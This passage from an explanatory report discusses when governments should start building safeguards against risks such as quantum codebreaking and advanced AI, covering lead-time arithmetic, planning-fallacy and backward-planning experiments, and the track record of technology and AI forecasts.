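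The secrecy period adds to the lead time. The International Risk Podcast's *Not If, But When* gives Mosca's estimate as a 10 percent chance of a quantum computer that can break current encryption within five years, and around 30 percent within ten. On those odds, a hospital that needs five years to change its systems has a 90 percent chance of finishing first. But if patient records must stay secret for another five years, the files it encrypted by the old method on the last day have only about a 70 percent chance of staying secret long enough, assuming that someone has copied them. The hospital can't make up the difference by working faster at the end.

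In the opposite case, people could build a safeguard badly by starting too soon. a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains* argues that calls to change all cryptography immediately ignore the costs and risks of moving early. a16z crypto invests in blockchain companies and so has an interest in how much work they face, but the article accepts that encryption for long-lived secrets can't wait. This exception fits the arithmetic, because secrets that attackers can store now and decrypt later need protection earlier than a system that only has to resist attack once a capable quantum computer exists.

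Some work can also start early while other work waits. In an earlier essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord considered which kinds of work on risks to humanity's survival are best done early. He called one drawback of early work "nearsightedness", because people see less clearly what a distant problem will require. But training people and choosing a direction early can make later work more effective, and work that requires a long sequence of dependent steps has to begin early. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* uses a mathematical model in which a single funder decides how much to spend each year on research and on influence to maximise the chance of success. The model produces a spending schedule, which is closer to the decision most governments face than a single starting date is.

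A government might also wait in the hope of a better forecast. In the worked example, a year's delay costs $1.5 billion, so waiting is worthwhile only if what the government learns in that year saves it more than that. Ord doubts that waiting will help with AI, because he expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only hurried and blunt responses will be possible.

### Planning for the scenarios where action helps most

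The readiness rule gives the odds for one project. People with limited time or money also have to choose between projects that suit different arrival dates. The most probable date isn't necessarily the best one to prepare for, because a month of work might do much more good if the danger comes early than if it comes late.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that each person now doing safety research on advanced AI provides a larger share of the total effort if the danger comes early, because only people already working on it can help. If it comes late, many others will have had time to contribute. He assumed that each doubling of total effort adds about the same chance of success, so an extra month of work is worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive a tenth as much total effort.

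He compared a "soon" scenario, in which AI with roughly human-level general abilities arrived within 20 years, with a "later" one in which it arrived 20 to 70 years away. His first model multiplies three ratios:

value of work on soon ÷ value of work on later = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ its relevance to later) × (total effort on later ÷ total effort on soon).

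The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, the early scenario was much less likely than the later one, but extra work on it was about three times as valuable.

That model assumes that work today doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the reverse, that effort grows exponentially and any boost today carries through to the end. The value of work then depends on how much people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, so work on the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He thought the truth lay between the two models.

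The case for the early scenario is therefore plausible but depends heavily on guesses. Only five people estimated most of the ratios, and they disagreed widely. Multiplying the lowest estimates for the first model gives about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt noted that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion. The models are more useful for identifying what to estimate than as evidence for either scenario.

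The main argument against concentrating on early dates is that it means giving up projects that take years to produce large benefits. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which needs about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of AI transforming the world within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. This calculation applies the readiness rule with a lead time of five years. A project worth twice as much as the best quick alternative would still be better after losing a fifth of its value. Ord thinks governments prepare too little for an early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk may prepare too little for a late one.

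One reader replied to Ord that most people in that field should still concentrate on early arrival. He argued that work designed for an early date usually remains useful if the danger comes late, whereas work designed for a late date helps less if the danger comes early. This is a good reason for some work, such as a security tool that engineers can keep improving, but it doesn't apply to everything. A ten-year training programme has to begin ten years ahead, and no quick project will replace it.

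Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that people should consider what success would be worth in each scenario. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Two researchers estimated that, if people prevented AI from seizing control, the outcome would be about 30 to 50 percent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone who could reduce the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by at least roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once may be able to do that, but funders probably can't, since it takes years to build organisations that could use large sums well. The two researchers say their ranking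 could have been different if they had made the estimates on another day, so the division between researchers and funders is more useful than the percentages.

A government that can pay for more than one safeguard may not have to choose a single scenario. Suppose that a quick safeguard takes two years to build and prevents 60 percent of the damage, while a full one takes five years and prevents all of it. Under the invented forecast, the quick one alone, started now, would prevent 53 percent of the expected damage, and the full one alone 55 percent. Building both would prevent 75 percent, because the quick safeguard would cover years 3 to 5 while work on the full one continued. On a loss of $10 billion, adding the quick safeguard to the full one is worth about $2 billion, provided that it doesn't take engineers the full one needs.

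## Experiments on planning, prediction and late completion

These calculations all need an estimate of the lead time, which usually comes from the people who will do the work. Psychologists have found that such estimates tend to be too short. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy. People believe that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. The planning fallacy differs from ordinary optimism because people can show it while being realistic about past projects.

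In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students in Canada who were finishing a thesis. They asked each student for a best estimate of the submission date, and when they would finish if everything went as well, or as badly, as it possibly could.

| What the students had to assume | Average prediction | Students who finished by their own date |
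|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Nothing in particular (best estimate) | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students actually took 55.5 days on average. That figure leaves out four who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average was longer. Only about half the students finished by their worst-case dates, so a minister who asks a project team for its worst case may get a date the team has only an even chance of meeting. The predictions were still informative, because students who gave later dates tended to finish later.

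In another of their studies, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71 percent of the thoughts were plans for the work, 3 percent were about problems that might come up, and 7 percent were about past experience. The students were 84 percent sure, on average, that they would finish by the date they gave, but only 44 percent did.

This fits Kahneman and Tversky's explanation that people take an inside view and ignore the outside view. Most of the students could remember finishing something late, but they tended to blame temporary causes specific to that project, more so than when they explained a friend's lateness. They therefore had little reason to expect to be late again. The study doesn't prove that thinking about the past would have helped. Students who mentioned the past were no more likely to finish on time, though too few mentioned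 it for a proper test.

### Using past experience

Buehler and colleagues then tried to make people use the outside view. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. Students who received no instructions about how to predict said they would take 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished earlier assignments, which made almost no difference. They predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible account of how that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

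So remembering the past wasn't enough, and people had to connect it to the current task. The method removed the bias but did not make individual predictions more accurate. The final group's predictions were wrong by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for students without instructions, because some were now too late and others too early. A government that used this method could avoid routinely starting work too late, but would still need to plan for a wide range of lead times.

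Asking people to imagine what could go wrong is a more obvious remedy, but it worked less well. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) reports an experiment in which students described how they would complete an assignment in the best case, the worst case or realistically. In the worst-case accounts, they finished about 0.7 days after the deadline on average. But the same students predicted they would actually finish 1.4 days before it, much like everyone else. They found their own worst cases implausible and disregarded them. People did consider pessimistic accounts when they predicted somebody else's finishing time.

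People may also underestimate how long a task will take because they consult the past but remember earlier tasks as shorter than they were. König, Wirz and colleagues, in *The effects of previous misestimation of task duration on estimating future task duration*, had 63 students build a Lego bird and colour in a dinosaur, in either order. Students who had to judge how long the first task had taken before predicting the second underestimated the second by less than the others did. For larger projects, this suggests keeping records of predicted and actual dates, since people may not remember how wrong they were.

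### Listing the parts of a task

Feasibility studies rely on breaking a goal into steps, which psychologists call unpacking. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested it in *If you don't want to be late, enumerate* (2004). They asked people how many days they would take to finish their Christmas shopping. Participants who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates than those who didn't. Kruger and Evans concluded that people tend to overlook parts of a task, and that listing them brings them to mind. The effect was weaker for tasks with few parts.

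Byram (1997) had already found no effect from unpacking, and later studies have not shown that it works reliably. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, found no effect when online workers unpacked a to-do list. In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reported that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was a matter of chance. Carney had not yet compared the estimates with actual finishing times.

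Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, asked advanced programming students to estimate their working time for whole projects and for the separate parts. Roy (2019) cites the result as a case in which unpacking a project into parts helped people who tended to underestimate, while other reviewers count it as a failure. Both readings may be right, since some students were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and a method that lengthens estimates helps only the optimists.

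The clearest finding was that the students' ranges were far too narrow. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1 percent tails of the students' estimated distributions, where only one or two in a hundred should have fallen. Breaking the work into parts did not correct this. A feasibility study could therefore list many steps carefully and still give far too narrow a range for the completion time.

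The steps people list also affect their estimates. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked 152 Italian students how long it would take to format a document. Students gave shorter estimates when the question mentioned quick parts of the job, such as adding italics and bold type, than when it mentioned no parts. They gave the longest estimates when it mentioned inserting unusual phonetic characters. In a second task, getting ready for a date, students gave longer estimates when the question mentioned an early step, taking off their jogging clothes, than when it mentioned a late one, putting on the clothes they had chosen. Mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway made no difference. These results suggest that a list helps when it includes slow steps that the planners had forgotten. A roadmap that lists the familiar engineering work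 but omits a two-year wait for a regulator might lead people to expect an earlier completion date than they would with no roadmap.

Detailed planning can also make predictions worse. Buehler and Griffin (2003) found that people who made a specific plan became more optimistic. The LessWrong post *Planning Fallacy* gives second-hand figures for a Christmas-shopping experiment that appears to be theirs. People in the comparison group expected to finish four days before Christmas, those with detailed plans expected to finish earlier, and both groups finished about three days before. Kruger and Evans had people list whom they needed to buy for, which shows how much there is to do. This experiment instead had people plan how they would do the shopping, which can lead them to imagine everything going well.

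### Planning backwards

Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) describe *Backward planning* as the first empirical test of planning from the end. They thought planning this way might interrupt the easy story people tell themselves when they plan in the usual order. In each of four experiments, they randomly assigned people to plan backwards from the last step, forwards, or without instructions about direction. Everyone then predicted when they would finish.

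The first two tasks were imaginary. In one, 232 students planned an afternoon of getting ready for a date at 8 p.m. Backward planners expected to be ready 31 minutes early, forward planners 43 minutes early, and the rest 45 minutes early. In the other, 136 students planned a 12-page paper due in two weeks, with extra marks for each day they handed it in early. Backward planners expected to finish 2.3 days before the deadline, forward planners 3.4 days, and the rest 3.8 days. The third experiment used real projects that 147 students had to complete within a month. Backward planners expected to finish 2.8 days before the deadline, forward planners 3.9 days, and the rest 4.0 days.

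Only the fourth experiment checked the predictions against what happened. Wiese and colleagues recruited, online, 187 people who had a project due within two weeks, such as renovating a bathroom or writing performance reports. Two weeks later, 125 of them reported that they had finished.

| How they planned | People who finished | Predicted finish (days before deadline) | Actual finish (days before deadline) | Prediction too early by |
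|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards | 44 | 2.82 | 2.64 | 0.18 days |
| Forwards | 43 | 3.91 | 1.98 | 1.93 days |
| No direction given | 38 | 3.00 | 1.79 | 1.21 days |

The backward planners' predictions were almost exactly right on average. The forward planners had also listed their steps in detail, which is further evidence that listing steps alone doesn't remove the bias.

Across the four experiments, backward planners predicted a later finish than other planners by an average of about 0.4 standard deviations (*g* = −0.39). If the predictions followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen backward planner would predict a later finish than a randomly chosen other planner about 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if there were no effect. The published summary gives the same effect sizes for the fourth experiment as for the first, which looks like a copying error, but recalculating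 from the averages hardly changes the result.

The fourth experiment's result is less impressive when split into predictions and finishing times. Backward planners were 1.75 days less biased than forward planners, but 0.66 days of that came from finishing sooner and only 1.09 from predicting a later date. They were 1.03 days less biased than people given no instructions about direction, and 0.85 of that came from finishing sooner. Among those who finished, neither the difference in predictions nor the difference in actual times was statistically significant on its own. Planning backwards may have helped people work faster, which would be useful but is different from making them more realistic, and the faster finish may also have been due to chance.

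Other limitations are that the projects were small and personal, and that people reported their own finishing dates. The comparison also left out 62 of the original 187 participants, because 26 didn't answer the follow-up and 36 answered but had not reported finishing. Since every project was due within those two weeks, the unfinished ones were probably the worst cases of optimism, and the true bias was probably larger than the table shows. The comparison kept 72 percent of the backward planners but only 59 percent of those without instructions, so the groups may have become less alike.

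It is also unclear why planning backwards had any effect. Backward planners usually said the exercise had given them new insights, but not in the third experiment. They expected more obstacles only in the first two experiments, and listed significantly more steps only in the first. In the first three, they were also more likely to picture time as coming towards them than to picture themselves moving through it. That difference disappeared in the fourth, the only experiment that measured bias. Without an explanation that holds across the experiments, it is hard to know which features of the exercise a government would need to copy.

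### When the date is already fixed

The people in these experiments planned backwards and then freely predicted when they would finish. A policy backcast usually starts from a fixed date, as the Danish one did, so it can't produce the more realistic predictions seen in the experiments unless someone then asks when the work will really be finished.

The participants also had an easier question to answer than a government does. Each had a deadline that was probably achievable, and predicted how much time they would have to spare. In the third experiment, Wiese and colleagues excluded 17 people who predicted that they would miss their deadline. A government with a target for 2030 wants to know whether it can be met by then at all, and these results don't show that planning backwards would help it find out.

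Planning from a fixed date could even make the estimate worse, because the date can act as an anchor, a number that people start from and often adjust too little. Wiese and colleagues accept that starting from the deadline may have anchored people's predictions, although they doubt that this explains the whole effect. In their experiments, such an anchor would have made predictions more accurate, because most people finish close to the deadline anyway. But if a safeguard will take until 2034 and the target is 2030, anchoring on the target makes the estimate too early. This is another reason to estimate the steps without looking at the deadline. Once the plan exists, planners can ask the engineers separately when they expect to finish.

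Fixing a date can help because deadlines change when people do the work. In the experiment with the hour-long computer exercise, students with a one-week deadline finished after 4.3 days on average, and those with two weeks finished after 9.1 days. Deadlines may also improve the work. In slides on the planning fallacy, Brunnermeier (2008) summarises an experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch in which people had three weeks to do three proofreading exercises. Those with a deadline each week found more errors and earned more than those with a single deadline at the end.

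If a task takes an hour and is due in two weeks, nearly all of that time is spare, so an earlier deadline could easily bring the finish forward. A deadline can't shorten steps on the critical path that are already going as fast as possible. Dates set by law or by a company's board are therefore most likely to speed up work that people have been putting off.

### Why a detailed plan can seem too likely

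Someone who reads a detailed plan may become too confident in it. Suppose a committee considers two statements about an AI company:

- The company will have protected its models against theft by 2030.
- The company will double its security staff in 2027, the government will require independent audits in 2028, and the company will have protected its models against theft by 2030.

The longer statement can't be more probable than the shorter one, because whenever the longer one is true, the shorter one is too (P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*)). Yet the longer statement may seem more believable because it explains how the company would succeed. The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts.

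In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman showed that professional forecasters make this mistake too. They asked some forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although relations could have broken down in many other ways.

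Unpacking can also raise judged probabilities, for a related reason. In their support theory (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge how likely an event is from the evidence its description brings to mind. Hadjichristidis and colleagues explain that, under this theory, people should think a death from "diabetes, influenza, pneumonia, or any other disease" more likely than a death from disease, although the two are the same event. As with task times, the effect depends on the examples. In a later experiment, the list "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" lowered people's estimates, probably because it drew their attention to less common causes of death.

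The same list of steps can therefore affect a committee in two ways. It may remind members of forgotten work and so lead them to a later date, but it may also make success by that date seem more probable. Newby-Clark and colleagues cite evidence that people who imagine or explain an event become more convinced that it will happen. Writing a roadmap plausibly has the same effect on the people who write it, though the experiments on shopping and coursework did not test roadmaps.

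A committee can check for the conjunction fallacy by estimating the probability of each necessary step and comparing these estimates with its estimate for the whole plan. If it gives the audit law a 40 percent chance and the plan as written a 60 percent chance, it has made a mistake. If the company could protect its models without the law, 60 percent might be right for the outcome, but then the law isn't a necessary step and the committee should state that in the plan.

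A list of several independent ways to reach a goal can also justify a higher probability estimate, because only one of them has to work. Before a committee becomes more or less confident because of a long list, it needs to know whether the items are alternatives or steps that must all succeed.

### From personal projects to large programmes

The size of the bias in these experiments varies too much between tasks to give a government a figure to add to its schedule. The students took 64 percent longer than their best estimates to finish their theses, but that is no reason to expect an encryption programme to overrun by 64 percent. The bias can even reverse. Thomas, Newstead and Handley, in *Exploring the time prediction process*, found that people consistently overestimated how long they would take to solve a simple three-disk puzzle. The record of large projects is better evidence of how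 late large programmes usually are.

The direction of the error is more likely to carry over. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Kidd in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long teams would take to overhaul equipment in power stations. The engineers made those predictions as a group, so their predictions resemble those behind a government plan more closely than a student's guess about an essay does. But planning backwards may work differently for groups, a question Wiese and colleagues leave open.

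People can estimate their working time accurately and still finish late, and this probably applies to organisations too. In the fourth backward-planning experiment, people expected to spend 17.4 hours on their projects and spent 17.3, yet on average they finished more than a day later than they had predicted, presumably because other things got in the way. An AI company's engineers might likewise be right that a security measure needs six months of work and still take two years, because they also have to launch products. When several organisations are involved, each may also have to wait for the others. A planner should therefore ask what else the staff will be doing, as well as how much work each step needs.

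The experiments also support asking outsiders for a date. In the last study by Buehler and colleagues, observers relied more on a person's past record than that person did, but they overestimated how long the person would take. An outside reviewer may therefore be too pessimistic. If the team says two years and the reviewer says four, either figure could be wrong, but the difference gives the planner a reason to ask what the reviewer expects to go wrong.

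None of these methods deals with people who give a date they don't believe. The students had little to gain from misleading anyone, and in one study they were just as optimistic when they knew that the researchers would check their predictions. A contractor who wants a government's money, or a company that wants to avoid regulation, may knowingly promise a date that is too early. Asking either of them to plan backwards or to remember past delays will not make the promise more honest.

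## How accurate technology and AI forecasts have been

A planner with a realistic lead time still needs a forecast of when a new technology will arrive. Researchers have checked several large collections of technology forecasts against what happened, and have run tournaments in which people compete to predict events. The results depend heavily on how far ahead the forecasters looked and what the researchers counted as correct.

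### Scoring a forecast

Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, divide forecasting into three steps: defining a question with clear criteria for settling it, collecting numerical estimates, and working out whose estimate was best. The first step rules out many predictions. Nobody can check the claim that robotics will become more important, because almost any later event would fit it. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) contrasts this with the claim that driverless ground vehicles will perform a defined military supply task by a given year, which someone could later check.

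The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true, but it doesn't account for confidence. Someone who is right half the time has judged their own accuracy well if they claimed to be 50 percent sure, but badly if they claimed to be 90 percent sure. The Brier score accounts for this by using the probability *p* that the forecaster gave the event. The score is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

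Researchers can rarely score long-range forecasts this way. In Open Philanthropy's 2019 report *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for lessons in past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much of value from them. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 that did not specify a level of accuracy. Some precise forecasts were still hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, the researchers found two sources with conflicting figures, one of which counted only people 15 or older.

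Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, and in most cases nobody could say what a simple rule, such as extending the existing trend, would have predicted. Without that comparison, a high hit rate may only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser's foundation paid for a new study of long-range forecasts to avoid these problems, but he advised readers not to draw major conclusions from that one either.

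### Technology forecasts since the 1960s

Three retrospective studies are still worth comparing, partly because they used such different rules. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, examined a list of forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked for the features that accurate forecasts share. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, assessed what writers in the 1990s had expected armies to have by 2020.

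| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by 2000 | Eight experts, on average, rated it at least a good prediction that had come true | About 45% correct |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated predictions of technological events | The event happened close to the predicted year, within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% correct up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond that |
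| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements from five sources, one of them a novel | The technology existed somewhere by 2020, at least as a fully tested system or in experimental use | Average score of 0.76 out of 1 |

Different scoring rules probably explain much of the gap between the long-range results of 14 percent and 0.76. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Fye and colleagues would count a miss, because 2005 falls outside the 7.5 years they allow either side of 2020. Kott and Perconti would count a hit, because the weapon did exist by 2020. Counting a miss is more useful to anyone planning a defence, because a defence ready in 2020 would have been 15 years late.

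Kott and Perconti also point out that they didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted. This limits what a government can learn from a high score, because the danger that harms it most may be one that nobody predicted.

Fye and colleagues found that longer-range forecasts were less accurate, even though they allowed those forecasts a larger margin of error. A prediction made 20 years ahead could be six years out and still count as correct, while one made five years ahead could be out by only a year and a half. Of the nine features they examined, only the time horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were the most accurate overall and the best at predicting when something would happen. Panels and surveys of experts produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened.

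A target-setter could use this by asking experts which dangers to prepare for, then looking for a measurable trend to help estimate the date, though the approach isn't reliable. New Space Economy describes a related 2012 report in which the consultancy The Tauri Group checked 1,055 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. The researchers found that six of eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing, but they could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate. Muehlhauser was not convinced by how Fye and colleagues estimated the accuracy of random guessing.

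Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. In the planning fallacy, by contrast, people nearly always expect to finish sooner than they do. Planners can therefore add time to an optimistic schedule and expect to do better on average, but no such correction works for a forecast of when a danger will arrive, because it may just as easily arrive earlier than forecast.

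All three studies found that forecasts about computing did better than others. About 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computers and communication came true, compared with half or fewer in every other field. In the military study, forecasts about sensing, communications and other uses of information scored 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. Albright suggested that the steady rise in computers' capability and the fall in their cost were already visible in 1967. This is mildly encouraging for AI forecasts, since AI has measurable trends too. But some of the best predictions of 1967, such as widespread business use of computers, were about the spread of something that already existed, which is easier to predict than when a machine will first be able to do something.

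Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind their list, though that statement can be read loosely. Muehlhauser (2017) noted that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds equivalent to between 17 and 83 percent. If they considered the 100 innovations on their first list more likely than these, they must have given each one a probability above 83 percent. They would then have expected more than 83 to come true, but only about 45 did. The failures included human hibernation lasting months or years.

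### What tournaments established

Forecasting tournaments avoid most of Muehlhauser's complaints because the organisers write precise questions in advance, ask for probabilities and score everyone on the same events. The best-known one was a four-year contest on political and economic questions, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of volunteers called the Good Judgment Project. Dardaman and Gupta report that it won easily and did better even than intelligence analysts. Tetlock and Mellers had picked out the top 2 percent of their volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, and grouped them into teams.

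Some people are reliably better at forecasting than others, but mostly over short periods. According to Open Philanthropy, most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary volunteers did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate then as they were 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but the tournament didn't test that. The results support relying on skilled forecasters for questions about the next year, such as whether a parliament will pass a budget, but most governance targets are further off.

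In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. He also collected forecasts of changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, found that specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

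*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, which discusses the same forecasts, reports the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Borders were harder to forecast, and even the five-year forecasts scored only 0.86.

These scores are very good for forecasts over 25 years, but they come from small samples and from questions that Tetlock and colleagues chose to give forecasters a fair chance. As they say, it was easy to see that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to acquire nuclear weapons. The scores also depend only on ranking. A forecaster who gave Pakistan a 90 percent chance and Ireland 60 percent would have ranked the two correctly, even though 60 percent is far too high for Ireland. The result is therefore stronger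 evidence that experts can identify which dangers to prepare for than that they can predict how soon those dangers will arrive.

Tetlock and colleagues also describe a common mistake in thinking about risk over time. If an event has the same independent chance *f* of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

People tend to underestimate how fast a yearly risk accumulates. A danger with a 5 percent chance of arriving each year has a 14 percent chance of arriving within three years and a 40 percent chance within ten. A minister who remembers only the 5 percent may approve a ten-year project without realising that it has a 40 percent chance of finishing too late. These figures assume that the yearly risk is constant, which is a poor assumption for AI because the systems are improving. If the yearly risk is rising, the ten-year figure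 will be higher than 40 percent.

### The record on AI

AI questions seem harder to forecast than most. Katzke (2024), writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites a review of a tournament on AI progress that Metaculus, a public forecasting website, began in 2019. The reviewers found that the tournament's forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Others who examined a different set of Metaculus's AI questions thought this assessment was too harsh, but agreed that AI was unusually difficult to forecast. For yes-or-no questions, Katzke gives a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.207. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25.

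The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to lead, has run the most informative test so far. In 2022 it asked 169 superforecasters and specialists 172 questions about threats to humanity. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* covers the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, some of which were about AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

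| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

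A forecast isn't necessarily wrong because an unlikely event happened, since events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. But all four results were surprising in the same direction. Because they shared a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, they are weaker evidence of error than four unrelated failures would be.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. If this pattern held in AI governance, dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner than forecasters expect, and the equipment to deal with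 them would arrive later. A few questions from two fields can't establish that, but a planner shouldn't assume that errors in forecasting the two arrival dates will cancel out.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to how many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend. This agrees with Fye and colleagues' findings on quantitative methods. To estimate when an AI capability will arrive, it is probably better to start with the trend line and ask a panel only for reasons to depart from it.

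Forecasts differ by nearly two decades on the larger question of when AI will match people at most kinds of work, a level often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published much earlier medians. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

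Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The institute's panel was asked to imagine a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that transformed most office work but was only an average barrister would not meet that standard. Metaculus's two dates are four years apart because one question sets a lower standard than the other. The answer to one of the 2022 questions depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. This makes the answer clear, but it also makes the question partly a forecast about Bostrom. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that he will affirm it, and specialists gave 9 percent.

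The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. If the panel gives an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is about 40 percent, lower than the even odds a reader might infer from the date. This figure is approximate because the median answers to two questions needn't fit together exactly.

### Setting a target when forecasts are decades apart

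Waiting for the forecasters to agree is unlikely to help. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament discussed their differences for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group changed its views much. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks, so a government cannot settle the disagreement by siding with whoever has the better record.

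A government can improve its forecasts somewhat by asking about specific capabilities instead of AGI. A specific capability is easier to define and may have a measurable trend, which AGI doesn't. For example, a plan to protect AI models from theft depends on when attackers will be able to break into a well-defended network, which could happen years before AI can do every office job.

Even when two groups disagree by decades about when a capability will arrive, much of their disagreement may not affect a government's decision. As an invented example, suppose a safeguard started now would be ready at the end of 2029. One group gives a 40 percent chance that the danger will arrive by then, and the other gives 2 percent. A government that finds them equally credible should use the average, 21 percent. If it thinks the first group has only a one in four chance of being right, it should use 11.5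 percent.

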